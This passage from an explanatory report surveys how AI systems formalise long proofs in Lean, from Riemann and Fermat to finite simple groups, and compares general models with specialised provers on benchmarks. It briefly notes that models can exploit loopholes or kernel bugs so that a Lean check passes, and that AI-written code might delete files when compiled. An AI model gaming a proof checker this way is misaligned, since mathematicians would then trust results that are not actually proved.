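    (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s other than −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The condition `s ≠ 1` is there because the zeta function is infinite at 1, but Lean has to assign it a value there. A mathematician can check these lines in a few minutes, though the lines also rely on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. The proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture would take far longer to check.

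The day after the announcement, members of the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the code proves Mathlib's statement. Torres compares their checks with four questions from a blog post that Kevin Buzzard had written earlier that month. To pass, the Lean version must mean the same as the usual hypothesis, and the files must compile, prove that version and not rely on a kernel bug. The group ran several proof-checkers, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, so it would probably have noticed a bug in one of them.

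The proof seems to have come before the formalisation. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He and Claude Found a Riemann Proof* (2026), Alpöge wrote that he had "discovered a proof" with Claude and that it had then been formalised in Lean. Torres cites a *Quanta Magazine* account of months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance. An earlier result by Claude on the zeros of the zeta function followed a similar pattern. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote a paper on its findings, and that two of the company's mathematicians examined it while Claude and another employee produced a Lean version.

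Claude is a general model, and nothing in these accounts suggests that a specialised prover found the argument. Checks in Lean may still have guided the work, since an argument of that length would be hard to keep correct without checking parts of it along the way. Training on Lean was much more clearly useful for the formalisation. No referee could have checked 250,000 pages of prose in a day, and a model that had never learned Lean could hardly have written 17 million lines of it.

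## Can models turn long research proofs into Lean?

Models can turn long research proofs into Lean. In 2026, a general model formalised the main results of two recent research papers for about $1,100, and a team of Claude agents formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Lean accepts the proofs, but the largest run to millions of lines, and much of that code is hard for others to reuse.

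The lemmas in a long proof are harder to formalise than the same number of separate lemmas, because they depend on each other. A change to one definition can break proofs thousands of lines away, and a lemma with a faulty statement can waste all the work built on it. Formalisers therefore start by fixing the definitions, stating every lemma with `sorry` in place of its proof, and recording which lemmas each proof will need. Many people or agents can then fill in the proofs at the same time.

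### A plan that agents can share

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LeanMarathon*, automated this whole process. Their plan is a single Lean file in which every lemma has a formal statement, a prose statement and a prose proof. For the earlier example about 8 dividing n² − 1, one entry might look like this:

```
@[blueprint "lem:even-product"
  (statement := /-- For every integer $k$, $k(k+1)$ is even. -/)
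  (proof := /-- By \cref{lem:parity}, $k$ or $k+1$ is even. -/)
  (title := /-- Product of neighbours -/)
  (latexEnv := "lemma")]
lemma even_product (k : ℤ) : 2 ∣ k * (k + 1) := by
  sorry_using [parity]
```

The last line marks the proof as missing and names the lemma it should use.

Four kinds of agent work on the file, all running GPT-5.5, a general model, in OpenAI's Codex without web access. A planner reads the paper and writes the file without any proofs. It tries to divide the argument so that a mistake in one statement would force few changes elsewhere. A reviewer then compares the target theorems with the versions the researchers supplied. The reviewer can't edit anything, so a repair agent fixes the problems it reports. Proving starts only after a review finds no problems.

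Each worker then takes one lemma whose dependencies already have proofs. Before attempting a proof, the worker checks that the formal statement provides what later lemmas need, and looks for a counterexample by trying small numbers or boundary cases. It may add helper lemmas, but it can't change the statement it has to prove. If it gets stuck, it files a report. After each round, the repair agent corrects the smallest connected part of the plan that contains the fault. It keeps every finished proof that still compiles and replaces the others with `sorry`.

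Every change has to pass seven automatic checks. Four cover bookkeeping, such as whether each entry has its prose and a unique name. A fifth checks that the file compiles with no errors or warnings except those about `sorry`. The last two require the prose proof to cite exactly the lemmas that the Lean proof uses, and every lemma to contribute to a later result. An earlier version of the system stalled because agents kept proving things that the paper didn't need. None of the checks tests meaning, so the reviewer still has to judge whether the targets are right.

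### Two papers, seven theorems

The two papers cover four Erdős problems, and AI had helped find both proofs. One paper gives conditions under which certain infinite sums are irrational. The other concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. The system proved all seven target theorems and the lemmas they needed, 258 results in total.

| Run | Target theorems | Results proved | Lines of Lean | Hours of agent work | Cost |
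|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrational sums (problem 1051) | 4 | 111 | 8,513 | 11.6 | $257 |
| Primitive sets (problem 1196) | 1 | 44 | 3,988 | 11.5 | $189 |
| Primitive sets (problems 164 and 1217) | 2 | 103 | 14,592 | 40.7 | $624 |

The hours count parallel work once and exclude time spent waiting for the automatic checks. The third run started from the second run's finished file and reused all 59 of its entries unchanged, so the third run's line count includes them. Each result cost about $4 on average.

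The difficulty was concentrated in a few places. In the first run, half of the 16 reported problems concerned one estimate, which the paper proves in three cases. Some reports exposed statements that were false as written. For example, one worker substituted values into a proposed bound and got 1 ≤ 0.

Other reports identified formal statements that were too easy to prove. Problem 1196 is to bound an infinite sum from above, but Lean gives a divergent sum the value 0. The first formal version therefore held trivially for divergent sums, so the repair agent added the condition that the sum converges.

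Aristotle, the hybrid prover that formalised several Erdős proofs in January, failed on both papers after tens of hours. This comparison is between complete systems, so it doesn't separate the effect of GPT-5.5 from that of the plan and the checks. Others had already formalised problems 1196 and 164, but not problem 1217 or the two general theorems in the paper on irrational sums. Both papers are in number theory, and Zhang and colleagues present their method as suited to fields where Mathlib already has the necessary background.

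### Fermat's Last Theorem

The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needed much mathematics that Mathlib lacked. Kevin Buzzard's project at Imperial College London has funding from 2024 to 2029 for a first phase, which would reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s without proving those results. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a complete proof by a general-purpose internal research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. The company did not say how much Lean the model had seen in training, so the run is evidence that a model doesn't have to be a specialised prover to do this, but not that it could do it without Lean in its training data.

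The argument follows Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor, with later simplifications. A counterexample to the theorem would produce an unusual elliptic curve, called the Frey curve. The proof shows that this curve must correspond to a modular form (a highly symmetric function), and then that it must also correspond to a modular form of a kind that does not exist.

Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic credits the later success to Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University. Peng is also a researcher at Anthropic. The developers' paper, *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), describes a site where users post formalisation projects and anyone's agents can contribute proofs. Each theorem has its own card, and the platform compiles each proof against only the statements of the theorems it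 cites, so dozens of Claude agents could work on different parts without waiting for each other. They could also search prose descriptions of the statements to find results to reuse.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a run that began on 7 August and ended with agents proving the last open statement on 17 August. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally suggested priorities, but wrote no other Lean and no mathematics. However, the agents adapted 106 files from two earlier human projects. They proved about 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,511, and these rest on some 533,000 smaller lemmas. The code has 13 million lines, or 10.5 million without automatically generated boilerplate. The run used about six billion output tokens, or roughly 200,000 for each theorem in the final proof.

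The agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case the first had only reasoned about. The agents were poor at judging difficulty. One step they expected to take weeks took two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part.

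Six billion tokens cost far more than most mathematicians can spend, but smaller projects need many fewer. Anthropic researchers also formalised Vinogradov's theorem (every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes) in three days, using three personal Claude subscriptions.

Buzzard told Anthropic that the proof is "robust enough to be built upon". But according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he says that we learn nothing about mathematics from it. Mathematicians had accepted Wiles's proof for three decades.

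### Finite simple groups

Mathematicians did learn something new from the next large project, an effort to formalize the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are for whole numbers, and the classification lists them all. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that in October 2026, engineers and mathematicians at the company directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean.

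Most of the problems they found in the published proof were minor, such as misprints and missing assumptions, but 34 were more serious. The worst was in a part called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) traces it to a 1986 proof, which makes a claim that is false for one group, PSL₂(49). With help from Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification, the team found another argument, which needed a new theorem.

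People seem to have played a larger part in this project than in the Fermat run. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues credit 31 people, eight of them for mathematical contributions, and say they gave the agents an initial plan. Huxiu reports that the system divided the work into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

Training on Lean probably helped in this project. Huxiu identifies the system as AxiomProver, which Axiom describes as a set of agents built to prove theorems in Lean. According to ZenML, which collects case studies of AI systems, AxiomProver uses general models with further reinforcement learning on Lean data. ZenML's description predates the classification by several months, so the models may have changed since. We also can't tell how much the extra training contributed without a similar run using models without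 it.

On Xena, Buzzard notes that the file that formally states this theorem imports over 250,000 lines of code, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that matter. Many of these define the 26 sporadic groups, which belong to none of the infinite families and are mostly missing from Mathlib. In November, Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions. He considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that they are right. If the list had left out a group, the statement would be false and could not have a proof. The proof is weaker evidence that no definition is too broad, because extra groups on the list make the theorem easier to prove.

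### Sphere packing and Navier–Stokes

The sphere packing problem asks how densely equal balls can fill a space of a given dimension. Hales, who led the formal proof for three dimensions, says it took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In early 2026, the company Math Inc. announced a completed formalisation for dimension 8. About a week later, it announced one for dimension 24, also about 500,000 lines long. Hales describes the dimension 24 formalisation as autoformalised but does not use that word for dimension 8. Math Inc.'s agent, Gauss, is a closed product, so outsiders can't tell whether its developers trained it specially on Lean.

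People still had work to do after Lean accepted the proof. Hariharan's 2026 talk, *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation*, uses sphere packing as an example of "canonising a verification", which roughly means turning checked code into a proper part of a library. The dimension 24 proof later shrank to about 200,000 lines, so at least 60% of the original code was unnecessary. The talk ends with the prospect of automating this step, which suggests that it still took considerable human effort in August 2026.

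On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid, and released a Lean version of the theorem at the same time. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that Lean also had a major part in parallel work by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. It isn't clear which model wrote OpenAI's Lean version or how much Lean that model had learned.

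Writing Lean while searching for a proof may also help a model find the proof. Anthropic reports that Claude seems to use partial Lean proofs to test its ideas, much as it uses numerical simulations. This is the developer's impression rather than an experimental result.

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October shows that having a proof does not yet guarantee a formalisation. Fewer than half of the papers came with any Lean code. Buzzard counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper settles a conjecture in commutative algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before some of the formalisations were finished.

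### What the code is worth afterwards

The formalisations of Fermat, finite simple groups and the Stacks Project (a large reference work on algebraic geometry) together contain about 72 million lines, nearly thirty times as many as Mathlib. Mathlib is much easier to build on, because people wrote and reviewed its lines for that purpose.

About two weeks after the Fermat run, Anthropic asked Claude what would keep its proof out of Mathlib. Claude answered that its versions of the famous theorems along the way cover only the cases the proof uses, while Mathlib needs general ones. It also said that the code has no comments and that over 900 files exceed Mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines. Mathlib itself has two files over the limit.

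The code also contains many duplicates. About two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. This duplication is a side effect of the method that made the run possible, because each agent proved its theorem in isolation and often had to re-prove small facts that another agent had already proved. Almost a third of the code by size is generated preambles that keep each proof's context fixed.

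Compiling the proof from scratch takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 gigabytes of memory. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory when he tried, so he borrowed a machine from Anthropic. Maintenance is also an ongoing expense, even though an agent can make the repairs. Moving from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, changed 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual repairs.

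Claude suggests that people writing proper Mathlib versions could still use parts of the code as a reference, including modular curves, Hecke algebras and other objects that Mathlib lacked. The bottleneck would then be human attention. Mathlib had over 2,600 open contributions in mid-2026, and its rules require contributors to understand everything an AI has written for them.

Some newer projects aim for reusable code from the start. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents 16 million lines of Lean covering all 7,500 pages of the reference work, with links to the original text. The company calls it the largest reusable library of formal mathematics and contrasts it with the classification, which Axiom built around a single theorem. The release is only a month old, so there has been little time to learn how well others can use it.

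Tau Ceti is a library that AI systems write and maintain, while people set and review its plans. It already contains the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups. If the project works, mathematicians could get reusable code without waiting for Mathlib's reviewers, though they would have to trust definitions that perhaps nobody has read closely.

### Can it become training data?

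Such machine-written code could ease the shortage of Lean training data. Assuming ten tokens per line, the Fermat proof alone would contain about 130 million tokens, twice as many as the GitHub code that NanoProof's developers tried. Expert iteration already trains provers on their own accepted proofs, so machine authorship is not a problem in itself. The theorems in the Fermat proof also build on each other over many layers, unlike the separate contest problems on which most provers train.

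Developers would first have to remove the copies and preambles, or much of the training would be spent on them. Even then, the model might learn to write long, isolated proofs when a project needs short, general lemmas. The shortened sphere packing proof and the Stacks library look more suitable for teaching a model to write such lemmas, although the quality of the Stacks library is still untested. Developers would also need to keep repairing the code as Lean and Mathlib change.

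The plan may be the more useful product for autoformalisation. LeanMarathon keeps a prose statement and proof beside each piece of Lean, and its checks require both to use the same lemmas. This provides paired examples from research papers for training translation models. The Fermat release is less useful for this because Anthropic removed the agents' notes before publishing it. LeanMarathon has only 258 proved results, less than a tenth of the 3,256 examples that Khaitan and colleagues needed for a clear improvement in matching project statements. But at about $4 each, another 3,000 would cost roughly $12,000.

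## Are specially trained provers still needed?

Most theorems on the public benchmarks no longer need a specialised prover. A general model with Lean as a tool now does as well or better, often for less money, although systems with extra Lean training still lead on some of the hardest tests. But general models are also trained on Lean code, in amounts their developers seldom disclose, so their success does not show that training on Lean is unnecessary.

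### A general model with a graph of lemmas

Kung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, make the case for general models with a system in which Gemini 3.1 Pro writes all the prose and all the Lean, with no extra training as a prover. LEAP first tries to prove a theorem directly. Gemini writes a proof in prose, translates it into Lean, and revises it using the error messages and a search of Mathlib. If that fails, Gemini plans some lemmas and writes a Lean sketch that derives the theorem from them. For the earlier example about 8 dividing n² − 1, with the odd number n written as 2k + 1, a sketch might look like this:

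```
lemma even_product (k : ℤ) : 2 ∣ k * (k + 1) := by
  sorry

theorem odd_sq (k : ℤ) : 8 ∣ (2 * k + 1)^2 - 1 := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := even_product k
  exact ⟨m, by linear_combination 4 * hm⟩
```

The theorem's own proof is complete. The lemma provides a number m with k(k + 1) = 2m, so (2k + 1)² − 1 = 4k(k + 1) = 8m. Only the lemma still contains `sorry`, and it becomes a new goal.

LEAP keeps its goals and sketches in what computer scientists call an AND–OR graph. A goal can have several sketches, and proving it requires finishing only one of them, which means proving all of that sketch's lemmas. Another sketch for this theorem might check the remainders 1, 3, 5 and 7 on division by 8. If two sketches use the same lemma, LEAP proves it once, and it rejects any addition that would make a lemma depend on itself. Gemini can also add lemmas that no sketch uses yet but that might be useful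 later.

Lean can check that a sketch is valid, but not that its lemmas are easier to prove than the theorem. LEAP therefore has a language model review each sketch before adding it to the graph. LEAP solved one hard Putnam problem within two attempts with this reviewer, but failed in eight attempts without it. In one failed attempt, Gemini unfolded some definitions to state a lemma, then folded them back up and arrived at the original theorem.

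Kung and colleagues tested LEAP on the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition and on Lean-IMO-Bench, their new Lean version of an existing benchmark of 30 basic and 30 advanced olympiad-style problems. Lean experts formalised all the statements by hand. For comparison, the researchers also ran Aristotle and another hybrid, the system from *Hilbert* (2025), in which a general model plans and a specialised prover fills in proofs.

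| System | Lean-IMO-Bench, basic | Lean-IMO-Bench, advanced | Putnam 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, 128 attempts | 10.0% | 0% | 0 of 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, 128 attempts | 20.0% | 3.3% | 0 of 12 |
| Hilbert (Gemini 3.1 Pro and Goedel-Prover) | 36.6% | 6.6% | 4 of 12 |
| Aristotle | 76.7% | 20.0% | 9 of 12 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.3% | 23.3% | – |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.7% | 43.3% | 12 of 12 |
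| LEAP (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 83.3% | 56.7% | 12 of 12 |

LEAP solved every algebra and number theory problem in Lean-IMO-Bench, but only 2 of the 14 in geometry, which is awkward to formalise. Its reported time for all 12 Putnam problems was 822 minutes, compared with 2,682 for Axiom's system and 3,889 for Numina-Lean-Agent. It also proved the nine Erdős statements that AlphaProof Nexus had solved, but because they were chosen for that reason, the result is weak evidence of how many others LEAP could solve.

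Gemini's scores depend heavily on the software around it. On the basic set, the same model solved 20.0% alone, 43.3% in Numina-Lean-Agent and 83.3% in LEAP. Training cannot explain these differences, though unequal budgets may. Part of LEAP's lead comes from sharing lemmas between branches of the search. A version that kept the branches separate solved 73.3% of the basic set and 40.0% of the advanced set.

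### Learning from error messages

Kung and colleagues also tested one part of LEAP separately. On the 30 basic problems, they compared 128 independent attempts with a single attempt followed by up to 20 revisions guided by Lean's error messages. With revisions, Gemini's score rose from 20.0% to 36.6%, while Goedel-Prover's fell from 10.0% to 6.6%. They conclude that reading errors and revising over many steps can matter as much as writing a correct proof on the first attempt.

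The result for Gemini is convincing, since it solved five more problems with far fewer tries. Goedel-Prover's drop from three problems to two could easily be chance. Lin and colleagues had trained that prover to correct itself over a few rounds, which is a different task from a single chain of 20. In tests by Klingner and colleagues, the same prover gained 16 points on miniF2F and 8 on miniCTX when it could see its errors. Those gains are probably too large, because the faulty setting made its supposedly independent attempts nearly identical, which lowered its score when it couldn't see its errors.

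General models have the most to gain from feedback when they are much better at mathematics than at writing Lean. On *CAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of computational and applied mathematics, models without tools gave correct prose answers 70% to 84% of the time, but the best completed only 19.67% of the Lean files within 32 attempts. GPT-5.4's completion rate rose from 11.70% to 44.00% when it could use Lean's feedback and search tools, using about two million tokens per problem. Kung and colleagues found a similar gap. Giving Gemini a correct prose proof did not raise the share of olympiad problems it solved within 128 attempts.

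So these general models were weakest at writing a long Lean proof without seeing its errors. Prover training is supposed to improve exactly this skill, and tools offer another way to address the weakness.

### Eureka and the falling cost

Specialised provers used to have the practical advantages of low cost and open weights (anyone can download the model and run it), but some general models now have both. *EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a public service that runs DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general model with open weights, on a supercomputer in Texas without any additional training. The model tries steps in Lean, edits the file, and can launch up to eight helpers. If a run ends without a proof, a new one starts from the saved file and notes.

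| Benchmark | Proved | Average cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | 670 of 672 | $0.17 |
| Putnam 2025 | 12 of 12 | $0.32 |
| 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 5 of 6 | $1.12 |
| 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | 5 of 6 | $2.56 |
| StochBench (graduate problems on random processes) | 354 of 450 | $0.21 |

Leanstral, a specialised prover, solved 587 of the PutnamBench problems at about $4 each. Eureka's figures include failed attempts, but they assume DeepSeek's off-peak prices and leave out hardware and energy. Much of the saving comes from the low price of text that the model has already processed. If that price were ten times higher, a PutnamBench problem would cost $0.45, still well below Leanstral's $4.

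Persistence also helped. The model proved 85.7% of PutnamBench on the first attempt and the rest after restarts. On the three olympiad and Putnam sets, the first recorded runs solved 5 of the 24 problems, and later runs brought the total to 22. A run could last up to 10,000 turns, and the instructions told the model that the statement was provable.

StochBench is the best evidence that Eureka doesn't depend on memorised problems, since the benchmark came out in 2026. Several of Eureka's developers also made StochBench. Eureka proved 111 of the 114 StochBench problems that use existing or shared definitions, but only 243 of the 336 that assume properties of objects missing from Mathlib.

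### What extra training still buys

The clearest evidence for specialised training comes from comparing a prover with the general model its developers started from. While making training data, Chung and colleagues had Qwen3-32B search Mathlib for help with Lean problems and write proofs. They then discarded those proofs and had Goedel-Prover-V2, which was built from Qwen3-32B, write new ones from the same search results. Qwen's proofs compiled 0.46% of the time and Goedel-Prover's 21%. The two models are the same size and used the same search results, so Lean training must explain most of the difference.

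Special training helped much less on ProofNet's textbook theorems. With 32 attempts at each, Qwen proved 13.4% and Goedel-Prover 21.5%, compared with 14.3% and 84.0% on miniF2F. Much of what the prover learned therefore seems specific to contest problems. Qwen also had the advantage of searching Mathlib, which Goedel-Prover no longer did. After training on 100 examples of searches, Goedel-Prover proved 25.8% of the ProofNet theorems.

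Extra training can also make a small model useful. Ganguly and colleagues collected results on VERINA, a set of 189 tasks in which a model must prove that a program meets its specification. Goedel-Code-Prover, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for such proofs, solved 68.8%. Five general models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Pro, solved between 10.6% and 19.6% without tools. Goedel-Code-Prover also used a search method that divides goals into parts, so its higher score isn't due to training alone. Eureka, with its tools, proved 188 of the 189.

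*Hilbert* gives another reason to keep provers. It describes them as very good at writing correct proofs of self-contained theorems but bad at using existing theorems and fixing errors, while general models have roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. AlphaProof's quick proofs of lemmas inside AlphaProof Nexus support this. But provers are probably this good only when theorems are self-contained in the way contest problems are. On small steps taken from Lean libraries, the best prover that Yang and colleagues tested did worse than Lean's automatic tactics when given one attempt.

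Systems with extra Lean training have also done best on some very hard problems. AxiomProver leads Lean's lean-eval leaderboard with 264 problems solved, including Milnor's theorem that an exotic seven-dimensional sphere exists. ByteDance's Seed Prover solved 45 to lead Lean's earlier leaderboard, when the benchmark was smaller. Developers choose whether to take part and how much to spend, so a general model's absence is weak evidence about its ability. The benchmark is also unfair to Aristotle, because its organiser usually dropped any problem that Aristotle could solve in a single query, according to Lean's design notes.

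Logical Intelligence reports a more direct comparison on 41 theorems from research papers. Its prover, Aleph, solved 14. Aristotle, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 solved 7 each, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6 each. These are the company's own figures, and much stronger general models have since appeared.

### Graduate problems

Kung and colleagues cite two benchmarks, TaoBench and FormalProofBench, as evidence that general models often do worse than specialised provers. On TaoBench, the provers outperformed the general models on statements with Mathlib's definitions, but they had 16 times as many attempts. FormalProofBench can't support the claim because its developers tested no specialised provers.

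*FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 general models on 200 problems from graduate exams and textbooks. The models could search Mathlib and run Lean for up to 40 turns. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 33.5%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 18.5%. Some failures came from errors in using Lean rather than in the mathematics. On one problem in probability theory, both models split an infinite union of sets into a finite part and a shrinking remainder. Gemini then applied lemmas about real numbers to Lean's separate type of non-negative real numbers, and Lean rejected the proof. Claude used lemmas for the right type and succeeded. More practice in Lean could teach a model to avoid mistakes like Gemini's.

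The benchmark's successor does include provers. Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) tests models on 100 private problems and reported these results at the end of October:

| System | Solved (of 100) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100 | $0.56 |
| Aleph | 100 | $9.35 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99 | $0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89 | $0.17 |
| Aristotle | 86 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54 | $0.13 |
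| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 | $0.78 |

The general models achieved these scores under tighter rules. They had 40 turns and had to fit everything into one proof, while Aleph and Aristotle could write separate lemmas. Aleph had a limit of $500 and 24 hours per problem, and Aristotle searched the web on 60 of the 100 problems. Vals AI describes a problem from Robin Hartshorne's algebraic geometry textbook that Aristotle proved when no general model could. Its proof included about 450 lines of supporting theory. Three Claude models now have perfect scores, so they must have proved that problem too.

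Low scores on this benchmark are harder to interpret. DeepSeek V4 solved only 16 problems, but nearly every proof it submitted was correct. It usually ran out of turns without submitting anything, so its score mostly measures whether it stops and submits a proof in time.

### One prompt for everyone

Klingner and colleagues tested general and specialised models under the same conditions and found that the specialised provers were competitive only on miniF2F. When given error messages, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 92% of the miniF2F problems and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 86% of the miniCTX problems. For mathematicians on a budget, the researchers recommend two general open-weight models, Nemotron 3 Super and GPT-OSS 120B, which cost less than a cent per correct proof.

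Giving all 14 models the same short prompt may not have made the comparison fair. Lin and colleagues trained the Goedel provers to expect a particular format, and with it reported 84.6% and 88.1% on miniF2F for the small and large versions. Klingner and colleagues knew this, and argue that a prover inside an agent would also receive unfamiliar prompts. That is a good reason to test provers this way, but the scores then depend on how well a prover adapts to a new prompt as well as how well it proves theorems.

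The miniCTX results may also overstate the general models' ability. Many of the 50 problems share names with lemmas now in Mathlib, such as `PadicInt.valuation_mul`. A general model from 2026 could have been pretrained on the human proofs, while the Goedel provers date from 2025. If so, part of the general models' lead on this set would come from training on Lean.

### Combining the two

Hilbert, Aristotle and AlphaProof Nexus all pair a general model with a trained prover. In Hilbert, the general model plans a proof and searches for relevant theorems, the prover attempts each piece, and Lean checks the result. When a piece fails, the system splits it into smaller pieces. Hilbert scored 36.6% on the basic set of Lean-IMO-Bench, higher than either of its models alone. But LEAP scored far higher with the same version of Gemini and no trained prover, so how a system organised its search mattered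 more than whether it included a prover.

A fair test of a specially trained prover's value would add one to LEAP and change nothing else. Kung and colleagues think such a hybrid could work well but did not build it. Srinivasan and Patawar suggest a similar design, with a general model as planner and a prover that has learned to use tools. Goedel-Prover regained its tool use from 100 examples, which suggests that this learning would take little data. The closest existing test is the AlphaProof Nexus comparison, in which adding AlphaProof helped on some problems and not on others.

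### Unequal comparisons

Most published comparisons of specially trained provers with general models vary several things at once. Goedel-Prover-V2 has at most 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading general models. It often gets 128 short attempts while a general model gets one long run with millions of tokens, and the general model usually has better software. Kung and colleagues' main results have all these problems. Comparisons can also favor the specially trained prover, as when it has a purpose-built search and the general models have no tools.

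Adjusting for each factor separately wouldn't work, because they affect each other. Srinivasan and Patawar ran three general models inside the same software:

| Model | Theorems about words (90) | miniF2F sample (32) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.7% | 96.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.9% | 34.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.9% | 56.2% |

Claude was well ahead of DeepSeek on one set and well behind on the other. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) also reports stark differences between general models running in the same software. A result for one model in one system may therefore be weak evidence about another model or system.

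### How much Lean has a general model seen?

Even a perfect comparison between a prover and a general model would not show how much the general model had been trained on Lean. When Ganguly and colleagues say that their model had no task-specific training, they mean that they did none themselves. DeepSeek, which made the model, may have done plenty. DeepSeek also made DeepSeek-Prover-V2, and Google made AlphaProof. Both companies therefore have the statements, verified proofs and checking software needed to include Lean in the reinforcement learning of their general models, but outsiders can't tell how much they do this.

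ProofBench results suggest that skill in Lean doesn't rise automatically with each new general model. Google went from 26 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro to 99 with Gemini 4 Argon, which could come from more Lean training, better reasoning or both. But xAI's Grok models went from 31 (Grok 4.5) to 51 (Grok 4.6), then down to 26 (Grok 4.7). Skill in Lean may depend on what developers choose to train on, though each model had only one run, and failing to submit in time could also explain Grok 4.7's lower score.

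Some evidence indicates that a model doesn't need to have seen much of a particular proof language. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) tested general models, without fine-tuning, on a redesigned language with unfamiliar syntax. The models worked on the proof's structure of nested steps and goals instead of writing the language as text. This suggests that good tools can replace familiarity with syntax. But the models had presumably seen plenty of proofs in Lean and similar languages, and may have relied on what they learned from them.

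The most likely explanation for the recent results is that general models are now trained on Lean. If so, separate provers could disappear even though training on Lean remains as useful as before.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

Ganguly and colleagues argue that researchers can credit a gain to one part of a system only if they vary the parts in every combination and keep the budget equal. To measure the effect of Lean training, researchers could make three copies of one general model. The first would train on Lean with rewards from the proof checker, the second would use the same amount of computation to train on mathematics in prose, and the third would get no further training. All three would then need a little practice with the tools, because a prover that had only stopped calling them could otherwise look incapable. Finally, each copy would attempt the same new problems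 with and without tools, using the same number of tokens.

The gain from training on Lean is the trained copy's score minus the untrained copy's, measured once without tools and once with them. If training mainly teaches lemma names and syntax, which a model can also look up or correct from error messages, the gain should be much smaller with tools. The copy trained on prose would show whether any extra mathematics would have helped as much.

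Chung and colleagues' results on ProofNet, with library search as the only tool, supply three of the four numbers:

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | – | 13.4% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 21.5% | 25.8% |

Lean training added about 12 points when search was available, but the model could barely write Lean beforehand and never received error messages. A current general model might gain much less.

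This experiment would measure only the effect of further training. To find out how much a general model benefits from the Lean in its pretraining data, developers would have to pretrain one version without that Lean, as Zhao and colleagues did with standalone programs. Lean makes up so little of the data that removing it would hardly change the rest of the mixture. Pretraining a model twice is expensive, so the first such test will probably use a small one.

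## What does a proof checked in Lean leave unsettled?

After Lean accepts a proof, people still have to decide whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper, whether the result is new, who deserves credit and whether anyone understands it. The checking software can also fail, but there are now good ways to reduce that risk. As of November 2026, nobody had systematically checked the formal statements for the 722 papers that OpenAI had released a month earlier.

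### Four questions

In his November post on Xena, Kevin Buzzard suggests asking four questions before accepting or dismissing a theorem described as "checked in Lean", especially when a model wrote the code. The questions, already mentioned in connection with the Riemann proof, are whether the formal and informal statements match, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a kernel bug. Buzzard disagrees with two common reactions to the phrase, which are to conclude that the theorem is definitely correct and to dismiss the check because Lean has had bugs and models exploit loopholes.

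Compiling a Lean proof means running someone else's code. Buzzard compiled Anthropic's Fermat proof in a sandbox (an isolated environment) because AI-written code could in theory delete his files.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports how a website written by AI models applied the four questions to 26 of its own Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26. But two files no longer compiled under the newest release of Lean, and 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the Lean code proved. Eight theorems also depended on a standard Lean axiom that the site had said they didn't use. The files hadn't changed, but the new release proved a basic fact about numbers in a different way. The kernels could not detect any of these faults. AI agents did the reading, so they may have missed other mismatches.

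### OpenAI's 722 papers

OpenAI published its papers on 6 October 2026. Three of them have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code.

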